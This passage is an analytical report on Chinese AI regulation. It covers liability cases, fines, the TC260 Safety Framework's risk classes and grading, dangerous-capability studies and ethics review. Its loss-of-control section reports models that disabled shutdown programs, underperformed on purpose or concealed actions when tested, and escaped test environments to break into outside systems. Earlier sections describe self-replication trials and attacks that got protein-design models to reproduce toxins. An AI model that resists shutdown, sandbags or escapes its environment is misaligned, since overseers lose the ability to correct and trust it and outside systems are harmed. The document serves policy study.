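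The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress fits best because it forbids research that violates scientific ethics. Authorities can order corrections, recover public research money and, in serious cases, temporarily bar offenders from publicly funded projects. Those sanctions would matter more to a university than to a company that pays for its own research. The company could also argue that skipping a review does not make its research unethical.

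The generative AI measures apply the penalties in the same four statutes, but Article 21 also lets regulators act where no other law applies. They can then issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses. The Ethics Review Measures have no such fallback, which is the main reason to class them as semi-binding even though they are worded as duties throughout.

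### Ethical compliance as a condition of filing

If a provider must register a service with the authorities, the regulator can put pressure on it without imposing a fine. Doubts about the provider's ethics arrangements can hold up the filing and delay the launch, and the regulator does not have to prove a violation first.

It is less clear how far Chinese rules make ethics a condition of filing. In its commentary on the Ethics Review Measures, Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article in its own translation contains that requirement. Article 26 only allows a company to skip expert re-examination where the filing or approval rules for deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI already require ethical compliance.

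Article 7 of both the recommendation algorithm rules and the deepfake rules requires providers to set up an ethics review system. The generative AI measures contain only a more general provision that providers should respect social morality and ethics.

Article 26 will probably matter most for systems that can influence public opinion, since they are on the re-examination list and usually need a filing. The chemical plant's control system does not offer content or recommendations to the public, so it would have no filing to exempt it and would still need expert re-examination. Exempting both would have been worrying, because officials who are used to checking a chatbot's political content are poorly placed to judge whether a machine might cause an explosion.

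### Voluntary standards as the regulator's test

Binding rules on AI often do not define exactly what compliance requires. For example, the generative AI measures require a provider to take "effective measures" to make its output accurate, but they do not specify how accurate it must be. An official judging a particular service needs more exact criteria, and the most exact criteria are often in voluntary standards.

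TC260's technical document of February 2024 was not binding, but it called on providers to assess their services against its checks and submit the results when they filed with the regulator. Providers of many public chatbots were required to file, so the document supplied the content of a compulsory step even though it was voluntary. A provider could try to prove its service safe in another way, but it would then have to persuade the regulator that its method was as good.

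TC260 also publishes practice guides, which rank below national standards. The draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (January 2026) describes the series as technical documents that offer guidance. A technical centre of the CAC helped draft it, as did Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group. Companies have good reason to expect the CAC to consult a guide that its own technical staff helped to write. The companies that took part could also influence criteria that regulators may later apply to them.

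A standard can gain force in this way only for the risks it covers. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks but does not mention loss of control. A regulator using the guide as a checklist would have no reason to ask about that risk.

### Courts that judge fault

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an Opinion on how courts should handle disputes involving AI. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, calls it a national benchmark for a field in which Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes. According to the court's own summary, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the Opinion has 24 articles and, in the absence of an AI law, rests on existing statutes.

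The Opinion is not a formal judicial interpretation, the kind of document that a Chinese court can cite as the legal basis of a judgment. *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (Cheng Zijiao, 2026) gives its number as 法发〔2026〕10号, whereas the numbers of judicial interpretations begin with 法释. Lower courts will probably still follow it, because the Supreme People's Court supervises their work and hears some of their cases on appeal.

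Under Article 3, courts apply the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code to harm caused with AI, unless a statute clearly provides for liability without fault or for presumed fault. An injured person therefore has to show that the company failed to take the care it should have. According to People's Daily's report on the Opinion (2026), the court did not want heavy liability to discourage innovation while the industry is young.

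Weak norms can enter a case when a judge decides how much care was due. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, lists the factors that courts should weigh:

- the setting in which the company used the AI
- how autonomous the system was
- how transparent the technology and information were
- the possible risks and how far they could spread
- whether it was technically possible to prevent the harm

Sun, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, ends the list with "and so on" but does not name ethical norms or technical standards. A claimant could still use them as evidence on the last two factors. If, before the accident, TC260 had described the danger and a way to prevent it, the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen or avoided it.

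A court in Hangzhou worked in a similar way, though with a binding rule. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claims in January 2026. The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*.

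To decide fault, the court then asked whether the company had strictly reviewed illegal content, clearly warned users of the tool's limits and taken practical steps to improve accuracy, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). The company had done all three, so the court found no fault. Liang considers this approach consistent with the generative AI measures, and the accuracy question closely resembles the duty in Article 4(5). In effect, the court used a duty that regulators enforce as a measure of care in a private lawsuit. Whether a court would treat a purely voluntary norm the same way is still open.

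In another case, however, a court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026).

Claimants have an easier task when AI is built into a physical product. Sun writes that self-driving cars and similar products fall under product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. Courts consider its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had. Standards matter more directly here because the Product Quality Law has long treated a product as defective if it fails a national or industry standard meant to protect health and safety. The worker hurt by the robot arm would have a strong claim if the arm failed such a standard, but a harder case if no standard covered the way it had learned to move.

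Two other parts of the Opinion encourage companies to be open. A developer that offers code modules free as open source, and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, may escape liability, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). It is uncertain whether a model's trained parameters count as a code module, which matters a good deal to companies that release open-weight models. Cheng also points to a rule on evidence. If a company holds relevant records and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's account of what they contain, so a company gains little by withholding its safety logs.

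The main weakness of lawsuits for damages is uncertainty. In *用司法为人工智能系牢"安全带"* (2026), Fang Jianzhong, a law professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, finds that the standard for judging fault and the limits of the exemption for open models are still not workable enough. Lawsuits also come after the injury. They may persuade a company to be careful, but they give nobody the power to inspect a dangerous model before its release.

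### The hard case: Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law (unrelated to Article 20 of the Ethical Norms) is a statutory provision in force since January 2026. It has the highest rank of any Chinese text on monitoring AI risks, so by rank alone it should be the strongest measure in the table.

In Geopolitechs' translation of the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI, "the state" is the subject of both paragraphs. The state promises to improve risk monitoring and supervision, and developers are not mentioned. The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which AI Safety in China describes as a list of general actions for the state. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* also introduces the new wording as being about state support for AI.

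Gong and Wang of the law firm Bird & Bird give Article 20 more weight in *Key Revisions and Compliance Recommendations of the PRC Cybersecurity Law*. They argue that it fills a gap because the old law did not deal with opaque algorithms, misuse of models or systemic risks. Article 20 does widen the law's subject matter, but it does not specify what companies must now do differently.

Article 20 could matter more as a basis for later rules. The CAC needs a basis in higher law for any new duty, and it could cite the state's promise to strengthen supervision if it wanted to require risk assessments of unreleased models. A company might object that the state's promise to act does not authorize the CAC to impose duties on others. The Ethics Review Measures do not cite Article 20 by name, although it mentions ethical norms and had already been in force for three months. Article 1 of the measures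 cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and "other relevant laws".

### What the raised fines punish

When legislators added Article 20, they also raised the law's fines. Gong and Wang point out that authorities can now penalize a violation itself, without waiting for serious consequences. The table draws on their comparison of old and new fines and on the amended text. All its figures are for companies.

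| Article | What it punishes | Old fine for refusing to correct the problem | New fine for refusing | New maximum for the worst consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Neglecting duties to protect a network | 10,000–100,000 yuan | 50,000–500,000 yuan | 10 million yuan |
| 65 | Breaking the rules on security testing or on publishing vulnerabilities | 10,000–100,000 yuan | 100,000–1 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
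| 69 | Failing to stop or remove banned content, keep records and report it | 100,000–500,000 yuan | 500,000–2 million yuan | 10 million yuan |

The figures for refusal under Article 61 apply to ordinary network operators. Operators of critical infrastructure face fines of up to 1 million yuan for refusal. For the gravest consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, the 10 million yuan maximum applies to both types of operator. Managers and other staff directly responsible can also be fined up to 1 million yuan each. Two other articles penalize selling uncertified security equipment and using unreviewed products in critical infrastructure.

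None of these fines punishes a company for breaking Article 20 or for failing to assess what its AI can do. They can still apply to AI companies, because an online AI service runs on a network and handles content. A provider that discovered its chatbot's false alert about a burst dam and left it online could be fined under Article 69. A power company that neglected its network security could be fined under Article 61 if attackers then used AI to shut down the grid. If the company's own AI system shut down the grid by mistake, with no lapse in network security, Article 61 would be a poor fit.

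Gong and Wang sensibly advise AI developers to carry out ethical assessments and study the effects of their algorithms early in research and development. But a laboratory would not incur any of these fines for ignoring that advice and never checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

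## Research into AI risks and how they are classified and graded

Article 8 of the Ethical Norms deals with finding AI dangers before they hurt anyone. It opens with an appeal to be aware of risk and think about worst cases, and then sets four tasks:

- study and judge the potential risks of AI development
- monitor and evaluate risks systematically and in good time
- set up effective early warning
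- become better able to control and deal with AI's ethical risks

Each task depends on the one before it. For example, until researchers find out whether language models can give useful help with a poison, a chatbot provider cannot know which conversations to monitor, how many suspicious ones should set off a warning, or what its staff should do next.

The Chinese verb in the first task, *yanpan* (研判), combines "study" and "judge". Officials use it for assessing a situation before deciding what to do, so academic papers alone would not complete the task. Someone also has to judge how serious a danger is, and Article 8 does not specify who.

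The article is in the chapter on management, which covers planning, policy, law, standards, funding and supervision, so it is mainly for officials and standards bodies. It does not clearly require a laboratory that trains a dangerous model in-house to study AI risks in general.

### Who has to do the research

The State Council set similar tasks in its 2017 plan for AI. It called for research into AI's effects on national security and secrecy, forecasts of the technology's direction, and a system to monitor AI safety and give early warning. It also told officials to pay attention to jobs in the short term and social ethics in the long term. These instructions were for the government and placed no obligations on companies.

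Articles 5 and 6 of the Ethics Review Measures (2026) also promote research but do not oblige any particular company to carry it out. There is a separate duty to review risky projects, but a company reviewing its own project has to consider that project's dangers, which is a much smaller job than finding out what a whole class of models can do.

In version 3.0 of the Safety Framework, TC260 calls for active study of agreed criteria for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. It does so in one clause of a long sentence about general principles, without specifying who should do the study or by when. The Chinese word *zhunze* (准则) can mean criteria, norms or guidelines, so the result could be a test for when a laboratory should stop training, or another statement of principle. Since the Safety Framework is not binding, no institution has to write the criteria.

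Officials organise much of this work, and outside experts contribute. The CAC guided the drafting of version 3.0. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer note that contributors to version 2.0 included Alibaba and Huawei.

Version 3.0 makes government departments responsible for improving rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation, while companies are to build safety into every stage from design to retirement, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei said China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. Wang is a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped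 to write version 3.0.

In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, gives some reasons for the gap. It finds that, compared with ordinary cybersecurity and data security, AI risks take more varied and complex forms, defences are still exploratory, and testing is harder.

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, outlines what rules for catastrophic risk might contain in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025). Weng argues that existing research treats AI too much like an ordinary social risk, and uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident to illustrate the kind of AI disaster to avoid. Weng proposes transparency, so that investigators can explain an accident and assign blame, and measures to stop harm from passing to later generations, including through energy use and the breakdown of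 social ties. To prevent accidents, Weng proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and spare capacity so that one fault does not bring down a whole system.

Thresholds are the closest of these ideas to what TC260 seems to want. They are also the hardest to agree on, because they require decisions about what to measure, what result is intolerable and who must act when a model reaches it.

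### Studies of dangerous abilities

Researchers have already tested some of the abilities that such criteria would have to cover. *SafeProtein* (Fan et al., 2025), by a team that included researchers in China and the United States, examines AI models that biologists use to understand and design proteins. These models have many medical uses, but a person might also use one to produce something harmful. The team built a benchmark from 429 toxin and viral proteins and tested whether models could be induced to reproduce them. Attacks on one leading model succeeded up to 70% of the time.

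The figure is high enough to show that the model's safeguards were weak, but it does not mean that seven in ten attempts would produce a weapon. The researchers worked with known proteins and judged the results by computer. An attacker would also need materials, laboratory skill and a way to cause harm with the product. The benchmark is most useful for comparing models and checking whether a new safeguard works.

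In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, Pan and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-replication, an ability closer to loss of control. They connected two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let them plan and run commands on a computer. They then told each model to make a working copy of itself in ten separate trials. Meta's model succeeded in five trials and Alibaba's in nine.

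TC260 had listed self-replication as a possible future danger only three months earlier. The researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them the tools, so the trials measured their ability to do it, not whether they would do so unprompted. A copy on a laboratory computer is also very different from one that finds its own computing power on the internet and evades people trying to delete it. But the models were small enough for many organisations to run, and both are old by the standards of late 2026.

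Another way to study risk is to count past incidents. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing with Chinese state backing, reports that recorded AI incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. Far more people used AI in 2024 than in 2019, and more people were recording its failures, so the rise does not show that each use became more dangerous. Incident counts also cannot show how likely an unprecedented disaster is.

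Li Zewei, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing tried to assess harm in one setting before it happens. Their *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* borrows a method from ecology for tracing how a source of stress, such as a pollutant, reaches living things and affects them. It treats generative AI as the source of stress and examines how faithful the AI's output is, how much people and infrastructure depend on it, and how well the authorities can manage it.

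In a trial of the method on AI that assists doctors, one risk that stood out was the informal spread of such AI. This would presumably include a doctor consulting a chatbot the hospital never approved. A regulator who inspected only the hospital's official systems would miss such use. The paper describes the trial as exploratory, and the indicators are preliminary, so the method helps organise an assessment more than it measures how dangerous medical AI is.

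### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts the dangers in the Safety Framework by where they come from. The table shows the classes in version 3.0.

| Class | Source of the danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Weaknesses in models, algorithms, data or computing facilities | Invented answers, poisoned training data, stolen model parameters |
| Application | Mistakes, misuse or attacks when people put AI to work | Hijacked agents, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
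| Secondary | Wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Disruption of social structures, AI escaping human control |

The official English text of version 3.0 uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for the third class, while the Chinese text uses *yansheng* (衍生) throughout.

The English text of version 1.0, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), has only the first two classes. The copy cited here is from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Geopolitechs says version 1.0 had all three, perhaps because that version already mentioned some wider social effects. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, TC260 made these effects a separate class in version 2.0 and added more on jobs, energy and education.

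The first class also shows how broad the term *anquan* is. Alongside technical faults such as models inventing facts, TC260 lists the risk that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. An engineer writing about AI safety in English would be unlikely to include that risk.

Many accidents involve more than one class. When the robot arm breaks a worker's shoulder, version 3.0 covers the injury under applications, in a part on AI with a physical body. It lists possible causes including invented decisions by the underlying model, perception errors, faulty control algorithms and broken hardware. Some of these are inherent weaknesses, which the factory probably cannot repair. The factory can put a fence around the robot and the developer can change the model, so a useful investigation would have to look at both the workplace and the model.

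Version 3.0 also covers dangers that arise when machines operate together. In a warehouse or a fleet of driverless vehicles, one faulty or hostile machine may disturb the others and turn a small fault into a chain of accidents. A manufacturer could miss these dangers even if every robot passed its individual tests.

TC260 pairs each class of risk with technical countermeasures, but these do not always address the whole risk. Version 2.0, for instance, warned that extremists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI systems that look up documents while answering. One countermeasure, as Sheehan and Singer describe, was to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of a model's training. That would limit the information in the model itself, but a system could still find dangerous documents elsewhere, so developers would also need to control what it can search and what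 it may answer.

The same authors criticised the document's remedy for flaws that spread from open-weight models into products built on them. The document called only for stronger assessment of the problem and did not explain how to reduce the danger.

### How the grading works

Classification shows where a danger comes from, while grading shows how much it matters. Version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems. In version 2.0, TC260 introduced grades for risk itself, based on three factors:

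- **Application scenario:** what people use the AI for.
- **Level of intelligence:** how capable the AI is and, in practice, how much it can do by itself.
- **Application scale:** how widely people use it.

SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The upper four names resemble the levels that Chinese emergency law uses for disasters that are happening or have happened, but the risk grades describe what might happen.

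Version 3.0 keeps the three factors, which TC260 names in its principle on risk. That principle also calls for countermeasures to match the grade, and Appendix 1 covers the principles of grading. The five names above are from version 2.0.

The same model can receive very different grades depending on what it is used for. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers, and a power company uses the same model to dispatch electricity, deciding from minute to minute which power stations and lines should carry the load. The grades in the table are illustrative.

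| Factor | Answering shop customers | Dispatching a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Questions about sizes, prices and returns | Infrastructure on which homes and hospitals depend |
| Level of intelligence | It answers questions, and staff decide on refunds | It plans and carries out changes by itself |
| Scale | A few thousand customers | Several million people |
| Plausible grade in version 2.0 | Low | Major or extremely serious |

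The shop and power grid systems have the same inherent weaknesses because they use the same model. If the model generates a false answer in the shop, a customer may buy the wrong shoes. If it generates a false reading from a power line, it may overload other lines and black out a city. The shop might need only a notice that the answers can be wrong and a way to reach a human. The grid operator would want long trials in a simulation, limits that the model cannot override, and staff who can take over at once.

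Changing one factor at a time shows how each affects the grade. If a human dispatcher has to approve every change to the grid, the scenario and the scale stay the same but the AI has less freedom to act, which could justify a lower grade. That depends on the dispatcher having time to think, because someone who must approve hundreds of suggestions in a night may soon accept them all.

In the shop example, scale could raise the grade. A wrong answer about whether a children's medicine is safe would matter far more on a platform with 200 million customers than in one corner shop. The scenario would also have changed from shoes to medicine, and the two factors together might justify a much higher grade.

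The Safety Framework does not settle such cases by itself. Sheehan and Singer find the grading in version 2.0 rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and report that its drafters wanted regulators in each sector to adapt it. An electricity regulator could define the grades by how many homes might lose power, while a health regulator could use the severity of likely injuries. The risk is that two regulators will give the same word, such as "major", very different meanings.

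Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classification and grading, which could make the method more exact. But SESEC describes the standard's subject as grading methods for AI *applications*, and this approach could underrate dangerous models that are never released. For example, a laboratory might train a model able to plan attacks on power stations and keep it in-house, with no customers and perhaps no application. The model would look harmless on scenario and scale. Only its level of intelligence could raise its grade, and a regulator might interpret that factor as general capability without checking for particular dangerous skills.

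Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who expects regulators to measure companies against version 3.0, supports the principle behind the grading. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he argues that the level of protection should depend on the specific risks that emerge as people innovate, not on a fixed balance between safety and innovation. This would spare the shop high compliance costs. The approach works only if someone notices when the shop's harmless assistant becomes able to spend money or give medical advice, and grades it again.

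### Other ways to grade a risk

Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, grade the risks of language models as high, medium or low. They record real incidents on standard "risk label cards", have AI and human experts analyse them together, and score the results with a modified version of the DREAD risk-scoring model.

Microsoft engineers devised DREAD to rate software flaws. The original version scores a flaw on how much damage an attack would do, how reliably someone could repeat it, how easy it is to carry out, how many users it would affect and how easily an attacker would find the flaw. A trick that makes a chatbot reveal private data might score high on all five, because anyone can copy it from a web page.

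This is more precise than "scenario, intelligence and scale", and a company could use it to decide which flaw to fix first. But DREAD was designed for attacks and fits accidents less well. For example, when a grid model misreads a sensor, there is no attacker to discover a flaw. A method based on past incidents also has little data for assessing unprecedented catastrophes.

Another paper, *基于可判定性理论的人工智能系统安全风险分类*, grades systems by whether anyone could prove them safe. It takes its levels from decidability theory, the branch of logic that studies which questions a step-by-step procedure can always answer:

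- **R1:** a procedure can prove before use that the system is safe.
- **R2:** a procedure can find out that the system is unsafe, but only after the fact, and it can never confirm that the system is safe.
- **R3:** no procedure can guarantee even to find the danger.

A robot arm that can take only a limited number of positions belongs in R1, because an engineer can check that it stays inside its cage in all of them. An agent that writes its own programs and works on the open internet looks more like R2. Deleting a company's files would show that it is unsafe, but even after a year of good behavior it could still do something harmful.

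The paper concludes that AI has not reached R3, but that safety work urgently needs to shift from proving safety in advance to controlling AI during operation. It recommends checkpoints, ways to undo actions, isolation, human approval and graded permissions, with a kill switch as a last resort. This practical advice holds even though every real computer is finite and could in principle be checked in all its states, because no tester has enough time to do so. A regulator who accepted the advice would be wary of any company claiming that tests before release had proved its agent safe.

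### Loss of control in three versions of the Safety Framework

"Loss of control" is a frequently used term, but *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing. The glossary separates two meanings, one in which a machine stops following its rules or people's wishes, and one in which people lose the ability to direct it.

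Malfunction and loss of human control can occur separately. A robot arm that swings without warning has malfunctioned, but a worker who can press the stop button still controls it. A power grid model might work as its designers intended for ten years while the human dispatchers forget how to run the grid without it, so that nobody can safely switch it off.

TC260 has described the danger of AI escaping human control in all three versions of the Safety Framework, and the description has become more concrete. In version 1.0, from September 2024, TC260 said it could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This was the first explicit scenario of its kind in such a document, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

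Version 2.0 repeated the scenario a year later and added that it might begin with sudden "leaps" in intelligence, in China Daily's English translation, beyond what anyone expected. Monitoring and early warning, which are among the other tasks in Article 8, work best when a danger builds up gradually. If a model became far more capable between two tests, the warning could come too late.

TC260 also added a principle on preventing loss of control and some practical measures. Under these additions, people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official commentary that the new material brought existential risks into policy and was among the most important changes, Sheehan and Singer report.

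In version 3.0, TC260 describes behaviour that people have already seen. Models may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. Drawing on industry reports, it gives three examples without naming the models:

- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown program so that they could carry on.
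- Some models recognised that they were in a test, and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
- Some models escaped from a test environment and broke into real outside systems in order to raise their scores.

The third example resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to investigate.

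TC260 classes this behaviour as an inherent weakness of models, along with invented answers. It treats cyberattacks that agents launch by themselves while pursuing a legitimate task as an application risk, and escape from human control as a possible secondary risk. Loss of control therefore appears in all three classes. This is sensible, because a model that disables its shutdown program needs a technical repair today, but keeping humanity in control in the long run also requires political decisions.

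The preface to version 3.0 also says that AI has begun to speed up its own development by improving itself, and calls for vigilance over whether the pace and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and manage. The earlier scenario of a leap in intelligence did not specify a cause. Self-improvement would be one, and monitors could measure it, for example by tracking how much of a laboratory's research its own models carry out.

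Observed cases make the warnings more credible than predictions alone did, but they do not prove the most extreme scenario. A model that cheats to get a higher test score need not be self-aware or want power. It may only have learned that breaking out is an effective way to score well, though the reason makes little difference to the company whose systems it enters.

### What version 3.0 adds on AI agents

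AI agents receive more attention in version 3.0 than in either earlier version. Appendix 2, which runs to nine pages in Chinese and is the longest of the three appendices, provides a framework for managing their risks. The main text groups those risks into four kinds. An agent for the shop in the grading example, with new powers to order stock and pay refunds, could run into all of them:

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | In the shop |
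|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals the agent's credentials, or its owner gives it too much access | A thief uses the agent's login to send refunds to himself |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misunderstands its goal, or an attacker changes the goal | Told to cut complaints, the agent refunds everybody |
| Use of tools | An outside program is faulty, or an attacker has tampered with it | A false price list leads it to order stock at ten times the usual cost |
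| Memory | The agent stores false or private information and later relies on it or leaks it | It shows one customer's address to another |

None of these requires a very intelligent system. How dangerous an agent is depends partly on what its owner allows it to do, so the simplest protection may be to withhold a permission. The shop could let its agent pay refunds of up to 50 yuan and leave larger ones to staff. This would help much less on the power grid, because a dispatching agent that cannot change anything important is of little use.

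In May 2026 the CAC and other Chinese agencies also issued joint guidelines on agents. The Straits Times reports that developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the dangers. This suggests that the shop's owner should be able to cancel orders the agent has already placed, as well as stop it from placing new ones.

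A guide to assistant agents followed in June, from a group that included Xinhua's website and CAICT. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (Cao Sufang and Xiang Simin, 2026) describes its five levels. An L1 agent has basic protection, an L3 agent is protected throughout its life cycle, and an L5 agent can withstand advanced and persistent attacks.

On this scale, L5 means the strongest protection, whereas the fifth grade in version 2.0 of the Safety Framework means extremely serious risk. A buyer can use the two together by first grading the job and then choosing an agent that is strong enough for it. A hospital would need a higher level than a shoe shop. Under the guide's special rules for sensitive work, a person must check any operation that moves money, and an agent's medical advice may not replace a licensed doctor's.

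To reduce invented facts, the guide recommends connecting agents to an authoritative body of knowledge and gives Xinhua's own material as an example. That could make an agent more accurate about laws and official statistics. It would also extend the reach of state media, and Xinhua has an obvious interest in the recommendation. For government agents, the guide also requires a review of ideological security.

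### How high a priority loss of control is

Although version 3.0 gives attention to loss of control, a report by one state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate focuses on whether AI could threaten humanity.

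There is also evidence of concern among China's top leaders. According to The Straits Times, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". That commits the leadership to an aim, but a leader can share that aim while believing that the danger is remote and that ordinary regulation will be enough.

Listing a risk in the Safety Framework does not show how much weight the authorities give it. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and ask how the Party ranks them. They expect control of political content to remain the top priority.

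The think tank's ranking is easiest to defend as a judgment about where to spend effort now. Fraud using faked voices and leaks of personal data happen every day, and officials know roughly how to reduce them. If officials think loss of control is unlikely in the next few years, they may reasonably give most of their staff and money to the familiar harms.

The argument is weaker for an irreversible disaster. Suppose that one danger has a 10% chance of killing 100 people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is 10 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so a ranking based mainly on likelihood would put them in the wrong order. Nobody can calculate the probability of losing control of AI this precisely. But the incidents in version 3.0 also make it harder to set loss of control aside as a distant problem, since they involve models that companies have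 already built.

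## Ethics review and safety assessment before release

A Chinese AI project may have to pass two checks before the public can use it. MIIT leads the ethics review, which starts while the project is still a plan and covers research as well as products. The CAC runs safety assessment and filing, which apply once a company has a generative AI service ready for the public. A chatbot maker may face both checks. A company building a control system for a chemical plant would normally face only ethics review, and a laboratory that develops a dangerous model but does not release it might in practice face neither.

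### How ethics review works

The Ethics Review Measures (2026) build on the science ministry's rules for all the sciences, the *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023). Those rules cover research on people and laboratory animals, and any other work that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. They still apply to matters the 2026 measures do not address, such as the size of a committee.

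The 2026 measures apply to AI research and development in China that may raise ethical risks in much the same areas, with human dignity added. They apply whether or not anyone plans to release the result. The developer first judges whether a project is risky enough to need review. Under the 2023 rules, its staff assess the project with guidance from its ethics committee, and the project leader applies for review if it falls within the rules' scope.

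Article 9 appears to require an ethics committee only where a company's research involves ethically sensitive fields, because it refers back to the 2023 rules, which set that limit. Geopolitechs reads the duty more broadly and writes that every company developing AI must set up a committee. A company that has no committee, or whose committee is not able to do the review, must send its risky projects to an outside service centre.

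The application has three parts:

- a plan of the project, including its algorithms, data sources, test methods, expected uses and expected users
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with measures to monitor them and a plan for emergencies
- a written promise to follow AI ethics and research integrity

The August 2025 draft would have required the risk assessment to cover "intended use, misuse, and abuse", according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final text mentions only the expected application, so applicants no longer have to address misuse. A company developing protein-design software could therefore assess the risks to patients and omit the risk that someone uses the software to make a toxin, although a careful committee would still ask about it.

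A committee needs at least seven members, including both men and women and people from outside the organisation. Together they must cover AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend a review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on a decision. Outside advisers may speak but not vote.

The committee judges each project on six criteria. The table applies them to a system that would run the reactors in a chemical plant.

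| Criterion | What the committee checks | A question for the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Whether the work has scientific and social value and its benefits justify its risks | Will automatic control prevent more accidents than it causes? |
| Fairness | Whether the data and design are reasonable and guard against bias and exploitation by algorithm | Does the system set a pace that staff cannot keep up safely? |
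| Controllability | Whether the system copes with extreme conditions and interference, users can intervene, and emergency plans exist | Can an operator stop a reactor when a sensor fails? |
| Transparency | Whether the developer reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks | Can operators find out why the system raised the pressure? |
| Accountability | Whether logs let others trace what happened, and whether staff are qualified | Could investigators reconstruct the hour before an explosion? |
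| Privacy | Whether the developer protects private data | Who can see camera footage of the workers? |

Of the six criteria, only controllability deals directly with accidents. The measures do not give it more weight than the others or set a score that a project must reach, so two committees could treat the same weakness very differently. Committees could take some detail from TC260's non-binding ethics and safety guidelines, which the World Internet Conference (2026) reported call for human control, emergency response and ways to intervene at key stages.

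Once it accepts an application, the committee has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or send it back for revision, and it can take longer over complex cases. The committee must review a revised project again (修改后再审), although Geopolitechs translates this option as "approval after modification". The second review matters for safety because it means a developer cannot proceed just by promising to fix a fault. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good, the committee must make a new decision within seven working days.

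After approval, the project leader must report changes in risk, and the committee must normally review the project again at least every 12 months. The committee can suspend or stop the work. Geopolitechs compares this to drug regulation. The comparison fits the repeated checks, but an AI developer can appoint the committee that approves its project, while a drug company does not appoint its regulator.

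Two members can review simple cases through a faster process. These cases are projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, small changes that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and routine follow-ups. If either member objects or has doubts, the case goes to a full meeting.

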